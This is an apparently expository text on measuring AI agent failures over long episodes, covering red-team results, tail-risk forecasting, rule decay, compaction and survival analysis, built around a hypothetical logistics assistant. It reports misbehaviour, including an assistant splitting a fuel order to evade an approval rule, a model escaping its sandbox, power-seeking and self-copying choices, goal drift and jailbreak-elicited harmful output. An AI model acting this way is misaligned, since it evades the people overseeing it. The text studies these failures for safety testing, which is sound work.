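In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used a model to attack Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker pursued five harmful objectives, such as getting the model to write a phishing email, in one conversation with each model. Each conversation lasted up to ten rounds of one attack and one response. Three judge models scored every response, and the conversation ended once at least two of them judged a response to be detailed, mostly usable help.

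Four of the 15 conversations ended in a failure, a rate of 26.7%. Slides on the same study by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues (2026) report 112 scored rounds, so the rate per round is 3.6%. Each conversation stopped at its first failure, so the count of four includes no repeats.

Three failures came in the first round, one in the second, and none in at least 85 scored rounds after that. The first-round failure rate was 20%, more than five times the average of 3.6% per round. A constant hazard of 3.6% per round doesn't fit this pattern, even though it predicts failures in about 30% of ten-round conversations, close to the observed 26.7%. It would also predict failures in 97% of 100-round conversations, which nothing in the later rounds supports.

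Using a separate hazard for each round gives the right answer. Three of 15 conversations failed in the first round and one of the remaining 12 failed in the second, so the risk of failure over the two rounds is 1 − (12/15) × (11/12), or 26.7%. The same arithmetic would work for any such record.

The data can't show why failures stopped after the second round. Some objectives may have been easy to achieve, so those conversations failed at once. The attacker may also have become less effective after the first round, since its training examples were all single-round attacks. The percentages are very uncertain because there were only four failures and each pairing had one conversation. They also describe models under deliberate attack rather than in ordinary use.

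### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

Conversion doesn't help when a test finds no failures, because a rate of zero per episode converts to zero per mission. Jones and colleagues address this problem for single queries. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one unwanted response when a model answers each of n queries once. If p_i is the elicitation probability of query i, meaning the chance that it produces an unwanted response, the aggregate risk is 1 − ∏(1 − p_i). This is the earlier formula with queries in place of turns. Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability.

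To allow for queries riskier than any in the test, Jones and colleagues extend the pattern among the riskiest test queries:

1. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p and spreads out the very small values.
2. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
3. They fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries, such as the riskiest one in 100,000.

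Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many distributions, but not all. The researchers simulate a deployment to forecast aggregate risk. They draw the probabilities for ordinary queries from the test and those for the rarest queries from the line, then put them all into the product.

They tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single riskiest query were that close. The average error for that query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must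 have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. But the probabilities were mostly tiny, so the average error in absolute terms was less than two percentage points.

For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 300. A 20-fold error is tolerable for judging whether a risk is nearer one in a million or one in a thousand, but far too large for a commander who needs to know whether the risk per mission is 2% or 40%.

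Another of their experiments tested something closer to dispositional failure. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and asked it multiple-choice questions in which it could choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the cases where no prompt in the test had raised that probability above 50%. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

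The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the test includes the riskiest kinds of query. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried it on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

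They also show that a rare kind of input can make the forecast wrong. In one experiment, users try to extract a password from a model, and the strongest attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. A line fitted to the weaker attacks doesn't show how well the strongest ones work. Similarly, if one supply task in 1,000 involves a situation that provokes the assistant, a test of 500 tasks will more likely than not miss it.

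### Applying the forecast to episodes

For an agent, the elicitation probability becomes the chance that a run of a given task contains at least one failure. This is much harder to measure. Jones and colleagues usually chose one exact sentence as the unwanted output and calculated the model's probability of producing it without generating responses. The logistics assistant could send an order at many turns, in different words and after different search results, so the test team would have to run each task repeatedly and count the runs that contain a failure.

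When Jones and colleagues used repeated sampling, they took at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries. The same number of 40-turn episodes would contain at least 40 million turns. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the number of samples by dropping queries that are clearly not among the riskiest. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another way to reduce it, which is to alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that fails more often, then reweight the results to estimate how often the original fails. A headquarters that rents a model over the internet usually can't do this, because it has no access to the model's internals.

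The test episodes also need to match those in deployment in length and surroundings, because both affect a task's probability of failure. The method can use results from 40-turn tasks to forecast failures across a larger number of 40-turn tasks, but forecasting failures in 200-turn tasks requires a second extrapolation that the fitted line doesn't cover. Multiplying the per-episode probabilities to calculate aggregate risk also assumes that one episode does not affect the next.

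Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to whole episodes in a small simulation where an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. Each layout counted as one input, and its risk score was how far the agent was expected to fall short of the best possible play. They put traps in only 0.15% of layouts so that a test of 96 layouts would usually contain none and the forecast would be too low. The experiment shows that the calculation can be done for episodes, but it gives little evidence about how accurate the forecast would be for a language-model agent on long office tasks.

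The headquarters' log records only one run of each task, so these probabilities can't be estimated from it. Running all 500 tasks 100 times each would take two million turns. A smaller first step is to rerun only the ten tasks that failed, many times each. If they fail again about one time in fifty, the risk is probably spread evenly across tasks and the estimate of 64% per mission is reasonable. If some of them fail half the time, the commander needs to know how many tasks of that kind the mission will contain.

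## How the risk of failure changes as an episode goes on

The headquarters based its estimate of 64% per mission on tasks of 40 turns. If tasks in the operation last 200 turns, the commander needs to know whether the assistant's risk of failure per turn stays the same as a task goes on.

A failure that shows up only in long episodes can have several causes, which need different remedies. Splitting the work into shorter tasks helps if the assistant forgets its rules over time, but it helps much less if the assistant breaks a rule whenever it finishes a draft, because it still has to write the same number of drafts.

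### Four reasons why failures appear late

A longer episode offers more chances to fail, so its overall risk is higher even if the risk per turn stays constant. At 0.05% per turn, about 2% of 40-turn episodes and 10% of 200-turn episodes contain at least one failure. OpenAI says that its long-running model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

The risk per turn may also rise. The assistant might lose track of an instruction it read 150 turns earlier, or one mistake might lead to others.

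In some tasks, the dangerous choice comes near the end. The logistics assistant has nothing to send until it has finished a draft, so its breaches will tend to come late even if its readiness to send orders never changes.

Other failures exist only across the whole sequence of turns. Suppose fuel orders above 10,000 litres need a colonel's approval, and the assistant splits an order for 30,000 litres into four drafts of 7,500. Each draft is acceptable alone, but together they evade the approval rule. The evasion appears late because it takes several turns to carry out, and the fourth draft is no riskier than the first.

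| Reason | Pattern in the log | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| More chances | The hazard is the same early and late | Longer episodes fail as often as the constant-hazard formula predicts |
| Rising risk per turn | The same choice goes wrong more often late in an episode | Place the choice early in some runs and late in others |
| A dangerous choice near the end | Failures cluster at one stage of the work | Move that stage earlier and see whether the failures move with it |
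| A failure of the whole sequence | Every turn passes by itself, but the transcript fails | Grade the same transcripts both ways |

Suppose nine of the assistant's ten first breaches came after turn 20. If nine-tenths of the drafts also came after turn 20, the risk per draft was the same in both halves, and the breaches came late because the task put most of the drafts late. If the drafts were evenly divided, the risk per draft was nine times as high in the second half. With evenly divided drafts and a constant risk per draft, nine or more of ten breaches would fall in the second half only about 1% of the time, but seven or more would fall there 17% of the time, so ten failures are enough to reveal only a very lopsided pattern.

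Comparing early and late turns within the same episodes can also hide a real rise in risk, because the riskiest episodes drop out early. Testers avoid this problem by deciding at random, before a run starts, how late the dangerous choice will come.

When a model is under attack, the timing of its failures depends on the attacker as well as the model, because the attacker decides when to push and what to try next. The headquarters' assistant sent its orders during ordinary work, so a closer comparison is with unprovoked failures, meaning those that nobody was trying to cause.

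### Hazards when agents fail for lack of ability

Much of the argument about risk and length concerns ability. METR, a research organisation, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. Ord's constant-hazard model assumes that the risk of failure stays the same throughout such a task. In February 2026 Ord dropped that assumption because Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's results with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution.

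The Weibull distribution has a parameter k that sets how the hazard changes with time. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length T, its chance of success on a task of length t is:

0.5^((t/T)^k)

Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. At that value the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. For humans, k was about 0.37. Applying the formula to a worker who completes half of all one-hour tasks gives these success rates:

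| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

As models improved over the years, k hardly changed. Their hazard shrank by the same proportion at every point in a task.

The choice of curve matters most to people who need high reliability. With T at one hour, an agent reaches 99% reliability on tasks of up to 52 seconds if k is 1, but only up to 3 seconds if k is 0.6. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull does and gives a 99% limit about 20 times as high. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he regards the 99% limits as deeply uncertain.

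METR's data show whether agents completed tasks of different lengths, but not when each failed run went wrong. To estimate a hazard from them, one has to assume that a four-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for three more hours. But long tasks may differ from short ones in many other ways, including difficulty.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) varied the number of steps while keeping the kind of task fixed. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models, most of them now old, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In one task, the agent followed a hidden chain, using a tool call to reveal each link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with eight links but only 13% of runs with sixteen. If the risk of failure at each link had been constant, doubling the number of links would have squared the success rate, giving 76%, so this model's risk rose steeply. However, a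 constant chance of success per step fit the data best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

Mittal also found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interpreted this as a rising hazard. But the agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so if the averages include steps taken after a first error, accuracy would fall towards the end even at a constant hazard. The paper's projections for well-known benchmarks are even less reliable. Mittal predicts 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average accuracy of 0.61 per step, but the paper's formula gives 2%.

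Both sets of results can be right. An agent working on one of METR's software tasks can often notice a mistake and fix it, which makes later failure less likely. In a chain of dependent steps, an agent usually can't recover from a mistake.

### Why the ability results may not carry over

An agent can commit a dispositional failure only if it has an opportunity and enough skill to use it. If the logistics assistant loses track of its task at turn 10, it never finishes the draft it might have sent. Frequent ordinary errors can therefore make an agent look well behaved. Greater skill makes dispositional failures more likely to appear, as with the OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox.

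Recovery differs too, because an agent can correct a bad calculation before it hands in its work but can't take back an order that a depot has already acted on. That kind of breach therefore lacks one of the mechanisms that could make the ability hazard fall.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions, as separate from declining accuracy. An agent could work accurately towards the wrong goal, or follow every rule while making more and more arithmetic errors. A tester should therefore not use k = 0.6 to forecast breaches of a rule, which the studies that follow count directly.

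### Rules that weaken over a long run

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in a scripted investigation of a software fault. On the second turn, the model read a file containing eight formatting rules. Some required things such as an incident number, and others forbade things such as bullet points. After some routine turns, the user asked for a detailed incident report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25.

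Gamage added long tool descriptions to some runs to see whether extra material weakened the rules. The runs without them, about 30 for each model and position, are closer to ordinary use. Only four models have separate results for each rule, and they differed widely in how often they obeyed the ban on bullet points:

| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
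| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mistral Large 3 included the incident number in every report, even at turn 25, so an overseer who checked only for that number would have seen nothing wrong.

This is good evidence of rising risk in two of the models. The same request came at every position, so the decline can't be due to a choice that only came up late in the run. Each percentage is based on one response per run, so it can't be due to extra chances to fail. A bullet point can also be seen in a single response, without reading the rest of the transcript.

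However, the percentages aren't hazards, because the runs continued after a violation. A model that used bullet points at turn 8 still had them in its history at turn 25 and may have copied its earlier formatting. Gamage acknowledges that this copying could inflate the later failure rates.

The decline is also less general than the paper's title suggests. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the bans on the word "however" and on the first person in at least 90% of runs at every position, while its compliance with a ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53%. GPT-4.1, an older model, broke at least one rule in 10% of runs at turn 5 and 3% at turn 25, but the rate fluctuated in between. All eight rules concerned style. Gamage argues that a ban on revealing passwords has the same structure, but didn't test one.

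In Gamage's data, the amount of text predicted failures, and the number of turns added almost nothing once text was taken into account. Two models also received neutral filler about as long as the tool descriptions. In one model, the content of the descriptions explained 62% of their effect and their length 38%. In the other, content explained all of it. In Mittal's ability tests, however, shortening the agent's history made success decline faster, so the number of steps seemed to matter more than the length of the text. A test team should record both the number of turns and the amount of text, since twenty turns of long stock reports may cause more failures than forty short queries.

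OpenAI has reported that its models follow rules less reliably as an episode goes on, both as agents and in chat. The models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and training them to remember better kept the long-running model aligned for longer. The account doesn't show whether the risk rose gradually or suddenly.

The statement about chat dates from August 2025, when OpenAI wrote that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", according to the news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that went against its safeguards. OpenAI was describing a risk that rises without an attacker, in models that are now old. It admitted that the failure can happen but gave no estimate of how often.

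OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates to detect subtle or changing signs of danger over time. The updates address a different cause of late failure. A message may seem harmless unless it is read with earlier ones, so a model can miss the danger even if it hasn't forgotten any rule.

*LOCA-bench* (2026) also reports that tool-using agents miss explicit constraints more often as their context (the text available to the model) grows. One model was told to keep a file's existing column names, but it never opened the file and invented its own. That could be due to carelessness or poor planning as much as disposition.

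*HANDBOOK.md* (2026) offers a test closer to a staff assistant's work. The agent receives a policy document of 20 to 124 pages and a separate request for work. It must still follow the details of the policy dozens of tool calls after reading them, and some policies require it to refuse. Headquarters could build a similar test from its standing orders.

### Rules lost when an agent summarises its history

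A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history approaches the limit, the software around the model often replaces older turns with a short summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the model continues without it.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect in 1,323 episodes with seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each episode began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work followed, and then a user asked for something that would break the rule. Each model did nine such tasks three times under each condition.

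No model broke a rule while the full history was available. After the history was compacted once, 30% of episodes contained a violation. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4 mini, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. When the models never received the rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes.

The loss of a rule from the summary explains the change in risk better than the length of the episode does. In 81 episodes whose history had been summarised, the model broke none of the 18 rules that the summary kept and 40% of the 63 that it left out. GLM-5.1 also obeyed its rules throughout a long history that had not been summarised. When it was given summaries written by DeepSeek's model, it broke the rules in 53% of episodes, so its good record depended on its own summaries.

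This kind of risk jumps when a particular event occurs. Suppose the logistics assistant's software summarises its history every 100 turns. A 40-turn test would never trigger a summary, so a team that used its results to forecast 200-turn tasks would miss this risk. Chen's compaction was deliberately aggressive, so a real system might lose fewer rules. When the summary's word limit shrank from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23% and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

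Not all of Chen's violations count as dispositional failures of the model. After the summary, the model could no longer see the rule, and emailing a contract to an outside lawyer is normally reasonable. The fault lies with the software that discarded the rule. The result is the same for a commander, so a test should cover the complete system and record what the model could see when it acted.

Rules specific to an organisation, such as the ban on sending supply orders, were the most vulnerable. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points after compaction, compared with 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. In a smaller test with three models, rules in a protected system message didn't weaken. Reinserting the rule after each compaction also brought violations back to zero.

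### High risk at the first step

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, found the opposite pattern in an artificial test with no attacker. They adapted the marshmallow experiment, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could either wait or end the run by taking the smaller reward. They ran the test 84,540 times with eight models, mostly small or old, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

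Runs ended at the first step 6.2% of the time. The paper reports that 17.6% of all runs ended early, but its counts of 14,025 early endings in 84,540 runs work out to 16.6%. The higher figure is probably an average that weights every experimental condition equally, regardless of its number of runs.

A tester who measured only the first step and assumed a constant hazard would have predicted that 72% of runs would end early, about four times the paper's figure of 17.6%. That figure implies an average hazard of only about 0.7% over the other 19 steps, roughly a ninth of the hazard at the first step.

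The combined curve for all eight models would mislead anyone choosing between them, because the pattern differs greatly from model to model. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to fail early, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a higher risk of failure at the start and again near the end.

The odds of taking the reward at a given step were more than eight times as high for agents assigned to play a child as for those assigned to play an adult. Some of the early failures may therefore come from a few conditions that encouraged agents to give in at once. The failure rate could then have fallen later because the runs most likely to fail had already ended, as in the chat services with a few risky conversations.

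The experiment tests whether an agent sticks to a choice under mild temptation. It provides little evidence about rule-breaking, because the instructions explicitly allowed the agent to take the reward at any time. Still, it shows that testers can't assume late turns are the dangerous ones, even without an attacker.

### Pressure and attack

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied how long models keep a correct answer when a user challenges it. They tested nine models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 700 academic questions. After a correct first answer, the user applied up to eight rounds of pressure, such as misleading claims, emotional appeals and supposed expert opinion. They recorded a failure when the model first abandoned its answer. The data contain 36,951 turns.

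Abrupt changes from one prompt to the next sharply raised the hazard. For GPT-4o, a one-unit rise in the measure of change multiplied the hazard by about 4.7. But greater total change over a conversation appeared to be protective, lengthening the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, depending on the model. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt as a conversation drifts.

I doubt that interpretation. Accumulated drift can only grow as a conversation continues, so conversations that survive longer accumulate more. The analysis that produced those factors used drift measures that summarised each conversation, which could make drift look protective when longer survival was the cause of the higher total. The paper also reports the opposite pattern, in which the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated drift lasted a median of 4.2 rounds, while low-risk conversations lasted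 about 7.8 rounds or more.

The timing of failures in the paper suggests that risk rose as the pressure continued. In a test set of 140 conversations, 88 failed, on average in round 5.7. If the risk had been the same in every round, the average for 88 failures would have been about round 3.9. But the prompts ranged from mild doubt to strong social pressure. If the stronger prompts tended to come later, the risk rose because of them rather than because of the length of the conversation.

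Risk under attack can also fall, as in Owiredu-Ashley's ADVERSA tests, where failures stopped after the second round. The attacker in those tests sought harmful material, while Li and colleagues' user tried to change an answer. Neither pattern should be treated as typical of attacks.

Testers often compare attacks that use one message with attacks that continue through a conversation. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, did so with two small models that read images and text. Higher scores mean safer responses:

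| Model | Single-turn tests | Multi-turn tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 48.3 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 56.2 | 24.7 |

The gap can't be attributed to length alone, because the single-turn and multi-turn test sets differed. Longer conversations also give an attacker more tries. If each try has a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten independent tries will succeed 89% of the time, even though the risk per try stays the same. A fair test would compare a ten-turn attack with ten separate attempts at the same request. Only a higher success rate in the conversation would show that the history had made the model easier to attack.

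Hu and colleagues then trained the models against attackers that adapted to their responses. The larger model's scores rose to 87.9 and 64.9, and the remaining failures moved to later turns. This is a real improvement, but a short test would exaggerate it, because a five-turn test would miss a failure that had moved from turn 4 to turn 9, even though it could still occur in use.

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) found that tool-using agents' refusals of harmful requests changed unpredictably with the length, type and position of text added to the context. Some models could accept one or two million tokens, but their performance fell by more than 50% at 100,000 tokens, on both harmless and harmful tasks. An agent may therefore complete fewer harmful tasks only because it has lost the ability to do them, so testers have to count refusals and failed attempts separately.

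Other studies test whether an agent keeps its goal under pressure during a long task. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) followed older models through more than 100,000 tokens. All of them tended to drift more when a long task required them to adapt and something pushed them towards another goal. Newer models did better in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), where they largely kept to their instruction to maximise profits in a simulated hedge fund despite the pressure. But when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted the same way.

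That result matters for missions with several agents. If one assistant hands a half-finished task to another, the second may inherit the first one's breach along with the work. Its hazard at turn 1 then depends on what happened before its episode began, and a test that starts every episode with a clean history will not measure this effect.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that the three models it tested more readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy than instructions that supported them. Violations tended to increase over time, especially when comments in the code argued for breaking the rule. An officer who keeps writing that troops are waiting for fuel might put similar pressure on the logistics assistant without meaning to attack it.

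### Testing the logistics assistant at different lengths

The headquarters can test which explanation fits its assistant by running the same supply task at several randomly assigned lengths, with identical drafts and the same rule. Some runs would reach the first finished draft at turn 10, and others only at turn 150, after routine checks of stocks and routes.

If the assistant sends the draft equally often in both groups, the extra turns have not raised the risk. If it sends the draft more often in the longer runs, the team should check whether a summary removed the rule. It can then repeat the long runs with the rule restated just before the draft. If the assistant then sends the draft less often, that would suggest it had lost track of the rule, and headquarters could use the restatement as a simple safeguard.

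Runs with an impatient officer should form a separate group, because mixing them with ordinary runs would give a failure rate that is accurate for neither. A grader should also read the complete transcripts in every group for failures such as splitting an order to avoid approval. If the longer runs prove riskier, the team will need test episodes as long as the real tasks.

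## Dating failures and estimating risk turn by turn

To tell whether risk rises during an episode, a test team has to record the turn at which each failure happened. This is easy when the failure is a single tool call, such as sending an order, but when a failure builds up over several turns, it isn't obvious which one to record.

### Which turn counts as the failure

Take the fuel order that the logistics assistant splits into four drafts of 7,500 litres to evade the colonel's approval. Suppose the assistant works out the split at turn 12 and writes the drafts at turns 18, 22, 26 and 30. An officer sends them, and the fuel leaves the depot at turn 38. A grader could reasonably choose any of three dates:

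| Rule | Date in this episode | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| First preparatory act | Turn 12, when the assistant plans the split | Showing how early a monitor could have stepped in |
| First violation | Turn 22, when the second draft takes the total past 10,000 litres | Measuring the assistant's disposition |
| First harm | Turn 38, when the fuel leaves the depot | Measuring consequences, which also depend on the officer and the depot |

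The rule affects the number of failures counted as well as their timing, because an assistant may plan a split and then drop the idea, or an officer may notice the drafts before any fuel moves.

Preparatory acts are much easier to spot in hindsight. A note about "four loads of 7,500" looks suspicious to a grader who knows what came next, but it would look like ordinary transport planning in an episode that ended at turn 15. If the note counts only when a violation follows, short episodes will seem safer than they are. A grader should therefore be able to apply the rule after reading only the turns up to the one in question.

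Barriers stop some attempted violations from taking effect. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, separates an agent's attempts from their effects. The chance of an unauthorised effect at a given turn is the chance that the agent attempts one, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, a model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. A grader who dated failures by their effects would record no failure in the 20 runs where the attempt was blocked. Attempts are the better measure of disposition, so graders should date a failure to the first attempt, whether or not it succeeded. Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations Bouke examined, only 23 even partly separated blocked attempts from successful ones.

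Graders who score each turn can date a failure to the first turn that scores below a threshold. Hu and colleagues set this threshold at 2 on a safety scale from −3 to 3. For their main results, they instead required a conversation's safety scores to average at least 2.8. A ten-turn conversation with nine scores of 3 and one score of 1 averages exactly 2.8, so it passes the averaging rule but fails the threshold rule.

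As with the unit of analysis, the team has to fix its dating rule before it sees any results, so that it can't pick the most convenient dates or drift between rules while reading transcripts. It helps to write the rule down with a few worked examples and have two people independently date the same sample of failures. The graders can record all three turns for every failure, as long as the team has named one in advance as the main date.

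### How grader errors add up

When a grader judges every turn separately, false alarms add up over an episode in the same way as real failures. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns, and the errors are independent, 3.9% of clean 40-turn episodes and 18% of clean 200-turn episodes will contain at least one false alarm. Longer episodes would then appear to fail more often even if the assistant never broke a rule.

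The headquarters' log of 500 episodes contained 30 breaches in 10 episodes. A grader with this error rate would add about 20 false alarms, spread across about 19 of the 490 clean episodes:

| Unit | True failure rate | Rate with 0.1% false alarms per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 0.15% | 0.25% |
| Episode | 2% | 5.8% |
| Mission of 50 episodes (calculated) | 64% | 95% |

The same errors inflate the turn rate by two-thirds and almost triple the episode rate. If the grader's mistakes clustered, for example because it always misread one type of stock report, they would affect fewer episodes.

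Missed failures have a different effect, which depends on how many breaches an episode contains. Suppose a grader misses one breach in five. If an episode contains three breaches, the grader overlooks all of them less than 1% of the time, but misses the first one 20% of the time and so dates the failure too late. If the episode contains only one breach, the grader records it as clean 20% of the time.

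In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a second check cut the measured failure rate from 9.8% to 2.0%. Petri, an automated auditing agent, tested the model against 205 rules drawn from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. It acted out an adversarial scenario of up to 30 turns for each rule. Automatic scoring flagged 20 of the 205 transcripts, but a closer review by Claude models confirmed violations in only 4. A separate breakdown of the audit lists 5 flagged and 2 confirmed transcripts for the same model, so the result also depends on how the auditor sets the threshold for a flag.

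The review rejected 16 flags, or 8% of the 201 transcripts without a confirmed violation. If every transcript had run for 30 turns, a grader judging one turn at a time would have raised that many false alarms with an error rate of only about 0.3% per turn. The scoring also covered 38 dimensions, and each one added another chance of a false alarm.

Reviewing only flagged transcripts can lower a failure rate but never raise it. The auditor therefore also spot-checked transcripts that the scoring had passed. In the headquarters' case, people could review the 29 or so flagged episodes and a random sample of the rest. A grader can also limit false alarms by judging each episode as a whole first, then dating the failure only in episodes that fail. It then has one chance per episode to raise a false alarm instead of forty, though it may overlook a brief breach in a long transcript.

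### Episodes that end before any failure

If an episode ends at turn 10 without a failure, the team knows only that the first failure would have come after turn 10, if at all. Statisticians call this censoring. It is common in medical studies, which often end while many patients are still alive.

It is better to count a censored episode as evidence only for the turns it lasted than to drop it or count it as a complete success. Dropping censored episodes leaves only the episodes that failed, which can't show how often failures occur. Counting them as complete successes treats ten clean turns as equal to a hundred.

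Suppose headquarters runs a second test of 1,000 supply tasks. It randomly assigns 600 to end at turn 10, 300 at turn 30 and 100 at turn 100, so the short tasks are no easier than the long ones. Suppose also that the true hazard of an unauthorised order is 0.01% per turn for the first ten turns, 0.05% for turns 11 to 30 and 0.5% after that. The commander wants to know the chance of at least one unauthorised order in a 100-turn task.

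### The life table

A life table divides an episode into stretches and counts, for each one, how many episodes were still running without a failure and how many then failed. The likely numbers for this test are:

| Turns | Episodes at risk at the start | First failures | Turns at risk | Hazard per turn | Risk of failure by the end of the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1,000 | 1 | About 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
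| 11–30 | 400 | 4 | About 7,950 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 31–100 | 99 | 29 | About 5,850 | 0.5% | 30% |

The team builds the table in four steps:

1. Count the episodes at risk. At turn 11 there are 400, because the 600 short episodes have ended and the one early failure was among them. At turn 31 there are 99, because one of the 100 long episodes failed between turns 11 and 30.
2. Divide the failures in each stretch by the episodes at risk. This gives 1/1,000, 4/400 and 29/99.
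3. Subtract each result from one to find the chance of getting through that stretch. The chances are 99.9%, 99% and 70.7%.
4. Multiply the chances together. The product is 70%, so the risk of failure over 100 turns is 30%.

No episodes ended partway through a stretch except by failing. If any had ended partway for another reason, the team would have needed shorter stretches to avoid counting them as at risk after they had ended.

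Other ways of using the same data give very different answers for a 100-turn task:

| Method | Calculation | Predicted risk over 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard in the opening turns | 0.01% per turn for 100 turns | 1% |
| Share of all episodes that failed | 34 of 1,000 | 3.4% |
| Average rate across all turns | 34 failures in 23,800 turns, or 0.14% per turn, for 100 turns | 13% |
| Life table | Separate hazard for each stretch | 30% |

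The opening turns are the safest, so their failure rate is a poor guide to later turns. The share of all episodes that failed is low mainly because 600 episodes stopped at turn 10. The average rate across all turns is closer to the risk per turn in a 100-turn task, but it gives too much weight to early turns. More than three-quarters of the turns it covers were among the first 30, compared with 30% in a 100-turn task.

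A simpler calculation gives the same 30%, since 30 of the 100 long episodes failed. The life table adds an estimate for every length up to 100 turns, such as about 10% for a 50-turn task. The short episodes still provide no information about risk in later turns, so another 10,000 episodes of ten turns would barely change the 30%. The table also gives no estimate of risk beyond turn 100.

False alarms distort a life table too. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per turn would add about 10 false failures to the single real one in the first stretch. The hazard would then appear to rise about fivefold, from 0.11% to 0.6%, when it really rises fiftyfold.

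### The Kaplan–Meier curve

The Kaplan–Meier curve shortens each stretch of the life table to a single turn. The statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the method in 1958. If n episodes are at risk at a turn and d of them fail, the chance of getting through that turn is 1 − d/n. The curve shows the product of these chances so far:

S(t) = ∏(1 − d/n), taken over every turn up to t

The curve starts at 100% and drops only when an episode fails. In the headquarters' test, the failure in the first ten turns lowers it by 0.1 points, because 1,000 episodes were at risk. The curve stays level when the 600 short episodes end at turn 10, but each later failure lowers it more because fewer episodes remain. One failure lowers it by about 0.25 points between turns 11 and 30, and by about 1 point after turn 30.

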